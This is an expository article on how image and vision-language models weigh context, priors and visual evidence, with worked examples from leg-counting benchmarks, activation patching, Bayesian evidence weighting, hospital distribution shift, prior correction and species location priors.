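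Vision-language models averaged 17.05% accuracy across seven kinds of altered or unusual image, and 75.70% of their answers were the familiar ones. For animals' legs, their accuracy was 2.12%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

The perfect scores on unaltered pictures show that the models had learned how many legs a dog has, but not that they could count the legs in a picture. A model that misses one of five legs in an altered picture will answer "four", so a familiar answer can also be a counting error. The yes-or-no questions are better evidence of bias. When Vo and colleagues asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and similar questions about altered images, the models were right only 25.11% of the time. Random mistakes would give about 50%, so the models were biased towards the familiar answer.

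Removing the background, or changing it so that the subject looked less familiar, raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. Errors that did not match the familiar answer rose from about 7% of all answers to 27%. The background therefore triggered many of the familiar answers, but the models also had trouble counting.

Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell and asked models how many marks it contained. The models were right 22.44% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers gave the number that fit the pattern. These answers could not have come from facts the models had learned from the web, so the models must have inferred them from the neighbouring cells.

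The models' vision encoders seem to capture how many legs an animal has, since a linear probe could read the leg count from their output with 95.26% accuracy. The rest of the model may not be able to use this information, however. Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4.

Newer models seem to do better. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) reports scores of 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 74.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. The paper used its own selection of 128 questions from the benchmark, so the improvement over 17.05% is uncertain. Editing the weights of Qwen3.8-27B to give it a finer view of the image raised its score to 78.4%, and also building in a counting procedure raised it to 91.1%. Many of its errors therefore came from how it counted rather than from a lack of visual detail.

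### Visible answers to questions about knowledge

Lietzow and colleagues found the opposite error, in which models answer from the image when the question calls for prior knowledge. They used 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked five open models either what colour this strawberry was or what colour a strawberry usually is. When asked about the usual colour, the models often answered "blue" instead of "red".

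| Altered image | Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-legged mammal (Vo and colleagues) | How many legs does this animal have? | Five | 2.5% |
| Blue strawberry (Lietzow and colleagues) | What colour is this strawberry here? | Blue | At least 86% |
| Blue strawberry (Lietzow and colleagues) | What colour is a strawberry usually? | Red | 17.7% to 55.7% |

(The strawberry stands for all the recoloured objects.)

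Only the first two rows can be compared directly, because both questions are about the image. The models did badly on legs and well on colour, probably because a strawberry's colour covers the whole fruit, while an extra leg is a small detail that affects the answer only if the model counts the legs. The question in the third row is about general knowledge, so the model should ignore the picture. The same model can therefore fail both kinds of test, by missing subtle evidence when it needs the image and following obvious evidence when it doesn't.

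The two papers also tested different models, and size may matter. Vo and colleagues mainly used large commercial systems, while Lietzow and colleagues used models with 3 to 10 billion weights. Among the Qwen models Lietzow and colleagues tested, the larger one gave the usual colour 55.7% of the time and the smaller one 17.7%. Vo and colleagues found that in two families of open models, larger models gave the familiar answer more often when pictures were altered. Both patterns would follow if larger models relied more on stored knowledge, which helps them name a strawberry's usual colour but leads them to miscount the legs on an altered dog. Researchers could test this by asking the same models both kinds of question about the same pictures, including how many legs a dog usually has.

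### Tracing the answer with activation patching

Lietzow and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of a model that determine whether it answers with the visible or the usual colour. They ran the model on the same image of a blue strawberry, once with each question, and saved its activations. They then repeated one run, replacing a single component's activation with the one saved from the other run. If the answer moves towards that of the other run, the component carries information that affects the choice.

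To measure the movement, they used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. Let D be the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue". The source run supplies the activation, and the target run receives it. Then:

restoration = (D after patching − D in target run) / (D in source run − D in target run)

Suppose D is 4 when the question asks for the usual colour and −4 when it asks for the visible one. If patching one component from the second run into the first lowers D to 2, the restoration is 0.25, so this component accounts for a quarter of the difference. A restoration of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the whole difference.

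Most attention heads had almost no effect, but between 2.5% and 4.8% of them stood out, mainly in the second half of the network. Lietzow and colleagues then set to zero the output of all the heads that promoted the switch between answers, using only pictures on which the model had answered both questions correctly. When the question asked for the usual colour, 68% to 96% of the answers changed to the visible colour. When it asked for the visible colour, only 0.8% to 7.5% changed.

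They conclude from this that the models answer from the image by default and need a small set of attention heads to answer from prior knowledge instead. They note that, in text-only models, Jin and colleagues found a more balanced trade-off between memory and a supplied document.

A simpler explanation is that some of these heads may only signal that the question contains "usually", since the two runs differed only in the wording of the question. Without those heads, the model would answer as if the question were about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their result may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts. As a check, they selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed. Removing those heads changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about visible colour. Even the highest figure is below 68%, but it makes it hard to say that the visual route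 was unaffected.

The pattern extended beyond colour. On strange scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, removing the corresponding heads changed between 38.1% and 59.3% of the answers based on prior knowledge, depending on the model, and between 3.7% and 14.3% of those based on the image. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models, though only 17 to 33 pictures per model were usable.

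These heads help explain how a model answers from prior knowledge when the question calls for it. They may not cause the errors on five-legged dogs, where the models gave the familiar answer even though the question was about the picture.

### Weighing text, image and prior

Whether a model follows its expectations or the input may depend on how strong each is. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) expresses this idea as a formula and tests it on conflicts between an image and a passage of text. In one example, the image shows a blue sky, the passage describes a grey one, and the model has to name the sky's colour. The aim is to predict which answer the model prefers, so neither counts as correct.

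Write T for the answer that the text supports and V for the answer that the image supports. The model's preference is the joint log-odds:

s = log [P(T | text, image, question) / P(V | text, image, question)]

A positive s favours the text and a negative s favours the image. The formula predicts it from three parts:

s = β<sub>T</sub>e<sub>T</sub> + β<sub>V</sub>e<sub>V</sub> + π

Barua and colleagues measured three quantities for each example. The prior π is the log-odds when the model receives only the question. The text evidence e<sub>T</sub> is the change in the log-odds when the model also receives the passage but no image, and the image evidence e<sub>V</sub> is the change when it also receives the image but no passage. The researchers then estimated one pair of weights, β<sub>T</sub> and β<sub>V</sub>, for each model and dataset. These weights express how much each kind of evidence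 counts when both are present.

When both weights are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, as in the pneumonia example, but with two independent pieces of evidence instead of one. Weights other than 1 describe a model that systematically gives one kind of evidence too much or too little influence.

The researchers blurred each image to six degrees, from none to very strong. They also replaced words in each passage with random words from the same dataset, at six levels from 0% to 100%. This gave 36 versions of each of 2,765 examples, drawn from document images, ordinary photographs and real-world scenes. The models' preferences shifted towards the text as the image became more blurred, and towards the image as more words were replaced.

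Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from the 11 combinations in which at least one source was intact, then used them to predict preferences on new examples in the 25 combinations in which both were degraded. R² is the share of the variation in the log-odds that the predictions account for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The other columns give ranges across the three datasets.

| Model | R² | Weight on text divided by weight on image | Text evidence divided by image evidence, both intact |
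|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 1.06 to 1.45 | 1.36 to 2.66 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.68 | 1.44 to 2.88 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.96 to 1.27 | 1.41 to 3.77 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.65 | 1.86 to 3.07 |

The models seem to blend the two sources. A rule that predicts a model's preferences using only the source that makes it more confident had an R² 0.22 to 0.35 lower than the weighted formula. Fixing both weights at 1 lowered R² by 0.14 to 0.32. Letting the strength of one source change the influence of the other raised R² by at most 0.001.

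The weights from the blur and word-replacement experiment also predicted preferences when the researchers weakened the evidence in other ways, by blacking out parts of the images or rewriting the passages to stay fluent but support the answer less. They predicted these preferences almost as well as newly estimated weights, with a difference in R² of no more than 0.021.

### How text can win with a smaller weight

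Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash give images more weight than text on all three datasets, but they can still follow the text when its evidence is strong enough. For example, suppose the prior log-odds are 0 and, before weighting, the passage shifts them by 3 towards its answer and the image shifts them by 1.5 towards the other. With weights of 0.6 for text and 1 for the image, the log-odds of the text answer are 0.6 × 3 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.3, which gives it a probability of 57%.

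These invented numbers resemble Qwen3.5-4B's results on ordinary photographs. The model leaned towards the image on document images, where its text evidence was only 1.44 times as strong as its image evidence, but towards the text on real-world scenes, where the ratio was 2.88. The weights had hardly changed between the two.

In 2025, Deng and colleagues described vision-language models as having "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues argue that much of this behaviour occurs because the text provides stronger evidence, not because the models prefer text as such. A passage usually states its answer outright, while a model has to work out the answer from an image. Measuring only how often a model follows the text is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

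The formula predicts which of two given answers a model will choose, not what it would write freely, although the predictions also agreed well with models' choices when they reasoned before choosing from a list. For Qwen3.5-4B, the prior counted for only about half to two thirds as much as the formula assumes. The main tests used small open models, and the experiment varied the evidence without varying the prior.

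Barua and colleagues therefore did not test conflicts with stored knowledge, but their formula may help explain the results with altered pictures. Without a passage, the formula includes only the weighted image evidence and the prior. For a five-legged dog, the prior for "four" is very strong and the evidence for a fifth leg may be weak. A picture of a blue strawberry is strong evidence of that strawberry's colour. It should not affect the models' answers about what colour strawberries usually are, but it seems to.

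### When wording overrides the image

Text can mislead a model without stating a false answer. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to fill in a missing word in a caption. One caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The correct word is "soccer", but "volleyball" is a likely guess from the caption alone.

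Fang and colleagues compared biased cases, in which a model kept a wrong guess from the text after receiving the image, with cases in which it corrected the guess. They asked the four models simple questions about each picture. In the biased cases, the models recognised that soccer was present 64.1% to 92.9% of the time, and were right about whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball 74.4% to 88.6% of the time. But when asked whether the women were playing volleyball or the men soccer, they correctly answered no only 16.1% to 29.7% of the time.

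The models often seem to have recognised the right sport but written the wrong word. However, they did well on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and badly on those whose correct answer was "no". A tendency to say yes would produce the same pattern, and one of the chest-radiograph models answered yes to everything. This tendency alone can't explain why the same models rejected 52.7% to 61.1% of the false descriptions in the cases they corrected, but it weakens the evidence that they had perceived the biased cases correctly.

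In a further analysis of 2,839 captions, all five models were less likely to give a correct word when the text alone made them strongly prefer a wrong one.

The wording of a question can similarly affect how a model interprets a picture with two valid readings. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) showed models the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. Adding "It's Easter" to the question made models more likely to report a rabbit. The same kind of shift occurred with 50 newly generated ambiguous images, which the models were unlikely to have memorised.

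The hints had almost no effect when the picture clearly showed only the other animal, so in these experiments wording mainly influenced the choice between readings that the image supported. The beach picture partly fits this pattern, because people in it are playing volleyball, though the women are not.

### When wording changes the representation of an image

In some vision-language models, the question can affect how the network represents the picture before it chooses an answer. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B simple scenes of coloured shapes, with the question placed before the image. They used a linear probe to predict from each shape's representation whether the question referred to that shape. The probe's accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose in the middle and later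 ones. When the preceding text described the shapes without asking about any of them, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

To test whether the model used this information, Song and colleagues calculated the average difference between a shape's representation when the question referred to it and when it did not. They added this difference to the representations of shapes that were irrelevant to the question, or subtracted it from those of relevant ones. For example, in a scene with one green shape, adding it to the representation of a blue cross could make the model report two green shapes. The intervention changed about 60% of correct answers to counting questions and nearly all correct answers to yes-or-no and spatial questions. Random changes of the same size had less effect.

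The instruction "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" also strengthened the information about shape in the later layers, and an instruction to focus on colour did the same for colour. Reversing such changes made the model less confident in its answers.

In one sense, this is top-down processing in a network without descending connections. The question and the image pass through the same layers, where information from the words enters the representation of the image. This is usually helpful, because it marks the objects that the question is about. The effect also depends on the order of the input. Some vision-language models require the image to come before the text, which reduces the words' influence on how the model represents the image.

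## What happens when the population or setting changes?

A model learns associations with context from its training data, so they can be wrong in a new hospital, with a new camera or for a different group of patients. The amount of harm depends on what has changed.

The link between context and label may change. Suppose a hospital used portable scanners only for its sickest patients and then begins to use them for everyone. Portable scans look the same as before, but they no longer indicate a higher chance of pneumonia. A model that uses this context now applies an outdated prior. A model that uses only the target evidence can rank patients as well as before, although its probabilities will be inaccurate if pneumonia has become more or less common overall.

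The target evidence may instead start to look different. A new scanner might show a hazy patch more faintly, or patients might arrive at an earlier stage of the disease. Both models then do worse. The score of the model that uses context may drop less, because context still helps it predict the disease, but that smaller drop can understate how much worse the model has become at recognising the disease itself.

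The context itself may also be new, such as a scanner that no training hospital had. With no images from that scanner in the training data, a model that uses context might respond as it would to the most similar familiar scanner, or in a way nobody could have predicted. A model that ignores the scanner avoids this problem as long as the disease looks the same.

Researchers call all of these changes distribution shift, but they usually group them differently. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes changes in how common each label is from changes in what inputs with a given label look like. The second category includes both a fainter patch and an unfamiliar scanner, because the input contains both evidence and context.

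When the population or setting changes, several things usually change at once. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared chest radiographs from the United States, Spain and Vietnam and found statistically significant differences both in how common the diagnoses were and in how the images looked. With collections this large, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the tests don't show which changes matter.

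### An example with three sites

Suppose a model learns from equal numbers of patients at two sites. At site A, 30% of patients have the disease, and at site B, 1% do. A finding appears in 50% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so its likelihood ratio is 5. The model can tell the two sites' images apart.

At site A, the prior odds are 30 to 70. The finding multiplies them by 5, which gives 150 to 70, or a probability of 68%. At site B, the same finding raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, or a probability of 4.8%. A model that gives these answers is correct at both sites.

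Suppose the model is now used at site C, where the prevalence is 10%. The finding is as strong a piece of evidence as before, so it should still multiply the odds by five, from 10:90 to 50:90, which is a probability of 36%. But the model has no prior for C. It outputs 68% if C's images resemble A's, and 4.8% if they resemble B's.

The model's answers are also wrong for patients without the finding. Their correct probability at C is 5.8%, but the model outputs 19% if C's images resemble A's and 0.6% if they resemble B's. If doctors treat everyone with a probability above 15%, they should treat only the patients with the finding. With this model, they would treat every patient at C if the images resemble A's and none if they resemble B's.

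### Why pooled tests flatter the model

A test on a mixture of patients from A and B would not reveal the problem. A predictor that uses only the site, ranking every patient at A above every patient at B, would have an AUC of 0.78 on this test, although its AUC within either site is 0.5 because all patients there tie. The AUC is the share of pairs of one patient with the disease and one without that the predictor ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Of the patients with the disease, 97% are at A, and of those without it, 59% are at B, so the predictor ranks 0.97 × 0.59 = 0.57 of the pairs correctly. In another 0.42 of pairs, both patients are at the same site, and these ties add 0.21.

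| Information used | AUC within A or within B | AUC on A and B pooled | AUC at C if all images resemble one site's | AUC at C if half resemble A's and half B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site only | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Finding only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Site and finding | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Information about the site raises the pooled AUC from 0.70 to 0.86 but doesn't help the model rank patients within any site. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospital systems showed the same pattern. The pooled AUC correctly measures how well the model ranks patients from all the sites together, but a doctor at site A never has to choose between a patient there and a patient at site B.

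The fourth column shows why an external test can also miss the problem. If all of C's images resemble A's, the wrong prior adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, so the patients' order stays the same. But calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates, gets worse. Although 10% of C's patients have the disease, the model's average prediction would be 26% if the images resemble A's and 1.2% if they resemble B's.

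The ranking gets worse only when the wrong prior varies from patient to patient. Suppose C has two scanners, one resembling A's and one resembling B's, and patients go to whichever is free. The model gives 19% to a patient without the finding on the first scanner and 4.8% to a patient with the finding on the second. The AUC falls to 0.60, lower than if the model ignored the scanner.

Calibration can fail badly in real data. The ideal calibration slope is 1, but Zech and colleagues report slopes from 0.047, for a model trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, to 10.4, for one trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. The model trained at Mount Sinai still ranked the NIH images much better than chance.

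*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of radiology systems, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity on external data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external validations. A prior that is too high would have this effect because it raises every score, which causes more false alarms but not more missed patients. An alarm threshold that doesn't suit the new site would also have this effect, as would patients with other conditions that resemble the disease.

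### Correcting the prior

If only the prevalence has changed, nobody needs to retrain the model. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a correction that reweights each class by the ratio of its new prior to its old one. With two classes it becomes:

corrected odds = model's odds × (prior odds at the new site / prior odds in the training data)

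The correction assumes that the model's probabilities were accurate under the training conditions. It also assumes that the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before, so patients with and without the disease must resemble their counterparts in the training data.

The new prevalence is often unknown, so Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate it from unlabelled cases. The procedure starts with the training prevalence as its estimate, uses it to correct the model's original outputs, and takes the average of the corrected outputs as the new estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate settles.

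In a test on artificial data, a small neural network was trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share instead of the estimate gave 94.0%. When the classes were still equally common, accuracy hardly changed, going from 87.0% to 86.9%. The test sets differed from the training data only in the class shares, as the method assumes.

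That assumption does not hold at site C. Prevalence was 15.5% in the pooled training data and is 10% at C, so the formula multiplies all odds by 0.61. The table gives the result for a patient with the finding, whose correct probability is 36%.

| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uses context, and C's images resemble A's | 68% | 56% |
| Uses context, and C's images resemble B's | 4.8% | 3.0% |
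| Ignores context | 48% | 36% |

The correction works perfectly for the model that ignores context. For the model that uses context, it does too little in one case and makes the answer worse in the other. In the training data, 97% of patients with the disease had images like A's, compared with 41% of patients without it. At C, either all patients have such images or none do, so the images in both classes differ from those in the training data, although the disease itself looks the same.

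Estimating the prevalence from C's own images fails. If they all resemble A's, the estimate rises with each round of the procedure until it reaches 100%. This happens because most patients with the disease in the training data were at A, so an image resembling A's was more typical of patients with the disease, even when it lacked the finding. If C's images all resemble B's, the estimate falls to 0%.

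Someone who knew that the model was treating C as A could use A's prevalence of 30% as the old prior in the formula and get exactly 36%. With a real network this is hard to know, because the context may be a mixture of markers, posture and grey scale rather than a named site. Two scanners at C would need different corrections. A single correction can't repair the ranking, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

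To avoid this problem, *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes dividing each class into subclasses and assuming that only the subclasses' shares change. In the example, the four subclasses would be patients with and without the disease at A and at B. Re-estimating their shares from C's images would give the right prevalence. Nobody has to name the subclasses in advance, but the method has to find ones that match the context that changed. The paper reports tests on synthetic and remote sensing data.

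A model may also learn to adapt if its training covers the kinds of change it will encounter. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) proposes choosing which inputs to use in each new environment. In its simulations, an alternative called contextual prediction was more accurate than this selection when the training shifts covered the test shifts and there were no irrelevant inputs.

### Equally accurate models that diverge

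Any model that learned the correct probabilities at A and B would face the same difficulty at C. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such cases structural failures, because the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use the context. The paper cites a skin-cancer network that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink showed which lesions doctors had judged suspicious, but it would be missing wherever the network was supposed to help make that judgement.

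Underspecification occurs when many predictors fit the training data equally well, so arbitrary details of training determine which one is produced. Predicting the course of an epidemic from early case counts is an example. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. This difference can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives the same early growth as β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days. In the standard epidemic model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% with the first pair and about 5% with the second.

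To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly, often changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Fifty image classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

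The random seed mattered much less on ObjectNet's oddly placed objects. The fifty networks averaged 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Since they all did almost equally badly, underspecification explains little of that failure.

How strongly a model relies on a shortcut can also depend on the random seed used in training. Researchers trained 100 versions of a language model called BERT to decide which noun a pronoun refers to, and all the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences that mentioned an occupation and whose wording was enough to determine the answer. The correlation between a model's gender preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. This correlation was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy, so relying more on the shortcut was not necessary for a good score.

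Several of their experiments used medical data. In one, the AUCs of ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera type supplied only 287 images, but the researchers judged the difference too large for the small sample to explain. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. We would expect such differences in a new context, because nothing in the training data had determined how the networks should treat it.

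In another of these experiments, on care-process variables, the researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the health records of US veterans. They shifted each patient's test data to a different time of day, and in a further test also deleted blood results not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the gaps between the models widened. Two models that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

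These changes affect more than care, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted results contain some information about the patient. But in a preliminary test, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary test data. A developer could therefore have removed the reliance on the time of day without lowering the model's score.

### When internal accuracy predicts external accuracy

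Internal test scores can be of some use in predicting how models will perform in other settings. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on internal and external data and often found a strong correlation between the two. The correlation held for variants of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife camera images, across different architectures, amounts of data and lengths of training.

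*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains how to use such a pattern. Each model is a point on a graph of external against internal accuracy. If the points lie close to a straight line, as measured by R², the line predicts a new model's external accuracy from its internal accuracy. External accuracy can still be far lower than internal accuracy. Wildlife classifiers, for example, make many more errors at new camera locations. A good fit means only that the classifiers that do better at familiar locations also tend to do better at new ones.

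This seems to conflict with the fifty image classifiers, whose ordinary accuracy did not predict their accuracy on altered images. But their ordinary accuracy differed by only a fraction of a percentage point. A trend can hold across weak and strong models and still not help in choosing among models that are almost equally accurate. D'Amour and colleagues found the same in genetics. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that performed similarly on British participants, but the rank correlation between the predictors' performance on British and non-British participants was only 0.135.

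The correlation can also break down across a wide range of models. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. They suggest that the correlation depends on how the shift changes the way features vary together.

When the link between context and label changes, the model with the higher internal accuracy can have the lower external accuracy. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour agreed with the label in 98% of the training examples and 2% of the external ones. An ordinary model was about 99% accurate internally and 14% accurate externally, while a model that used only shape scored about 85% on both. Choosing by internal accuracy would therefore have meant picking the model that did worse on external data. A weaker change could also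 reverse the ranking if it made colour unreliable enough.

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled data, often by measuring how confident the model is there. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets where context and label are strongly correlated and the mix of groups changes. This is probably because context can make a model confident even when it leads the model to the wrong label. The methods did much better when tested within single categories of PACS, a set of pictures in several artistic styles. Context can't predict the label there, because every picture in a category has the same one. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across categories. Because these results come from different datasets than the failures, they support the explanation but don't prove it.

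### Subgroup gaps in a new hospital

Even if a model performs equally well overall at a new hospital, its errors may affect different patients. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest radiographs from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections combined. For each network, they measured the gap between two demographic groups in the more harmful error, which was either missing a disease or calling an ill patient healthy.

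Networks with a higher AUC in Boston consistently had a higher AUC elsewhere, but their fairness gaps between patient groups transferred less reliably. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 (fluid around the lungs, by age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung, by sex and race). It was below 0.5 in eight combinations and negative in five of those, where the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

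One possible reason is that AUC depends only on ranking, while error rates depend on where each patient's score falls relative to a threshold. If a network's prior becomes too low for one group but stays right for the other, the network will miss more disease in the first group even if it ranks patients within each group as well as before. The evidence may also become harder to recognise in one group than in the other.

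Yang and colleagues describe a network whose error rates for women and men diverged only when it was used in a new setting. The network was trained at Stanford to recognise radiographs with no abnormality. There, it wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of −0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the difference was 3.2 points, to the disadvantage of women. The error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. No test at Stanford would have revealed this, and the researchers wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI.

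The researchers also compared ways to choose a network using only data from the original hospital. On average, choosing the network whose internal features revealed the least about patients' demographic traits led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This fits their finding that networks that encoded these traits more strongly tended to have larger gaps in the original data, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations they highlight.

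The reported p-value for this strategy's advantage is extremely small, but it seems to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages, and resampling more often can make such a p-value smaller. The 42 comparisons behind those averages also reuse the same five external collections, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

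## When is a model right to use context?

The European toad and the spiny toad look alike but tend to live in different parts of Europe. A photograph may not contain enough evidence to tell them apart, but a naturalist who knows where it was taken can often name the species. A model that ignores the location will make avoidable mistakes.

### Species and where they live

Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, put this knowledge into a separate network. It receives the place and date of a photograph, but not the photograph, and estimates how likely each species is to occur there at that time of year. An ordinary classifier scores the image, and the method multiplies the two results:

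P(species | image, place, date) ∝ P(species | image) × P(species | place, date)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so a final step divides each product by the sum of all the products. The formula assumes that image and location are independent given the species, and that all species are equally common overall. If some species were more common than others, both factors would include a species' overall frequency, and multiplying them would count it twice.

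On photographs of 8,142 species from iNaturalist, the prior raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.7%. Nearly all of this gain came from the location, since accuracy was already 72.4% without the date. With a better image classifier, the prior still raised accuracy from 66.2% to 77.5%. On two other test sets, the gain was about 8 percentage points. But on photographs of everyday things such as iPods, which look the same and turn up everywhere, the location raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 50.7%.

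Newer models can gain even more. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that give a probability to each answer on a list instead of writing text. For each iNaturalist photograph, the list held the 20 species that an image classifier ranked most likely. One model, GLiDE-27B, chose correctly 28.4% of the time from the photograph alone and 35.4% when the prompt included the coordinates. Multiplying its probabilities by a location prior raised its accuracy to 54.8%. The three other open models gained about as much from the prior, but none gained on everyday photographs.

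The location prior scored 48.9% without any photograph, so location could account for much of GLiDE-27B's final accuracy. Location is also unusually useful here because an image classifier has already narrowed thousands of species to a shortlist of 20.

These gains depend on the prior being accurate where people use it. The network by Mac Aodha and colleagues learned only from sightings, and its training treats a species as absent wherever nobody has reported it. Most of the sightings come from North America, Europe and New Zealand. In places with few photographers, the prior could rule out an animal that lives there. The test photographs have the same geographical bias, so the measured gains do not reflect such errors.

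How a system handles gaps in its knowledge therefore matters. According to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), SpeciesNet, a system for wildlife cameras, filters its predictions by the country where the camera stands. A strict filter of this kind gives every species it excludes a prior probability of zero, which no photograph can overcome, so the system would never name an escaped or newly arrived animal of that species. *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (2023) handles missing data more cautiously, leaving the image classifier's score for a species unchanged if its range model does not cover that species.

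### Pre-test probability

Doctors also use a prior, called the pre-test probability, which is the estimated chance, before a test result arrives, that a patient has a disease. Badgeley and colleagues describe how it affects care for suspected hip fractures. If a doctor strongly suspects a fracture but the radiograph looks normal or unclear, the usual next step is an MRI scan.

Suppose that radiographs show 90% of hip fractures and wrongly suggest a fracture in 5% of intact hips. (These numbers are invented.) A patient whose chance of a fracture was 50% before the test still has a 9.5% chance after a normal radiograph. For a patient who started at 3%, the chance falls to 0.3%. Only the first patient clearly needs another scan, even though the two radiographs may look identical.

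Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much such information helps. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest radiographs, with or without the patient's clinical history, and compared the estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The history reduced the average error by 4.0%. Part of even this small benefit may be an artefact, because the specialists had read the same histories. The histories also included laboratory results, which can be target evidence and not just context.

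### When the prior is hidden in the answer

A separate location prior is easy to inspect, replace or leave out. A network that learns context from the pixels gives only one number, and the user can't tell how much of that number comes from the target evidence. A hospital that wants to correct the prior for its own patients would need to know which prior the model applied to each of them. Anyone who combines the number with other information also risks counting twice whatever the network has already used.

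Suppose a typical patient has a 3% chance of a hip fracture. Old age multiplies the odds by 4, youth divides them by 4, and a suspicious line on the radiograph multiplies them by 5. The model has learned to recognise age from the bones, so its score already accounts for age. A doctor who thinks the score reflects only the line will adjust for age again.

| Patient with a suspicious line | Correct probability | Probability with age counted twice |
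|---|---|---|
| Old | 38% | 71% |
| Young | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The doctor becomes too confident about the old patient and may dismiss a real fracture in the young one.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who made this mistake by using Naive Bayes, which combines pieces of information as if they were independent. They repeated the simulation with care-process variables added.

| Other information | AUC without the image | AUC with image score added as if independent | AUC of the single model |
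|---|---|---|---|
| Patient traits and symptoms | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Traits, symptoms and care-process variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The losses from assuming independence were small (0.02 and 0.01) but both statistically significant. Adding the image score under this incorrect assumption was still much better than leaving it out. With patient traits and symptoms, it gained 0.05 of a possible 0.07.

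Even these losses may not be entirely due to double-counting. Naive Bayes also treats the patient's traits as independent, and the single model received ten numbers describing the image instead of one score. On the other hand, AUC could fail to reflect errors in probability as large as those in the invented example. The simulation also combined the information with a formula, and doctors may do this better or worse.

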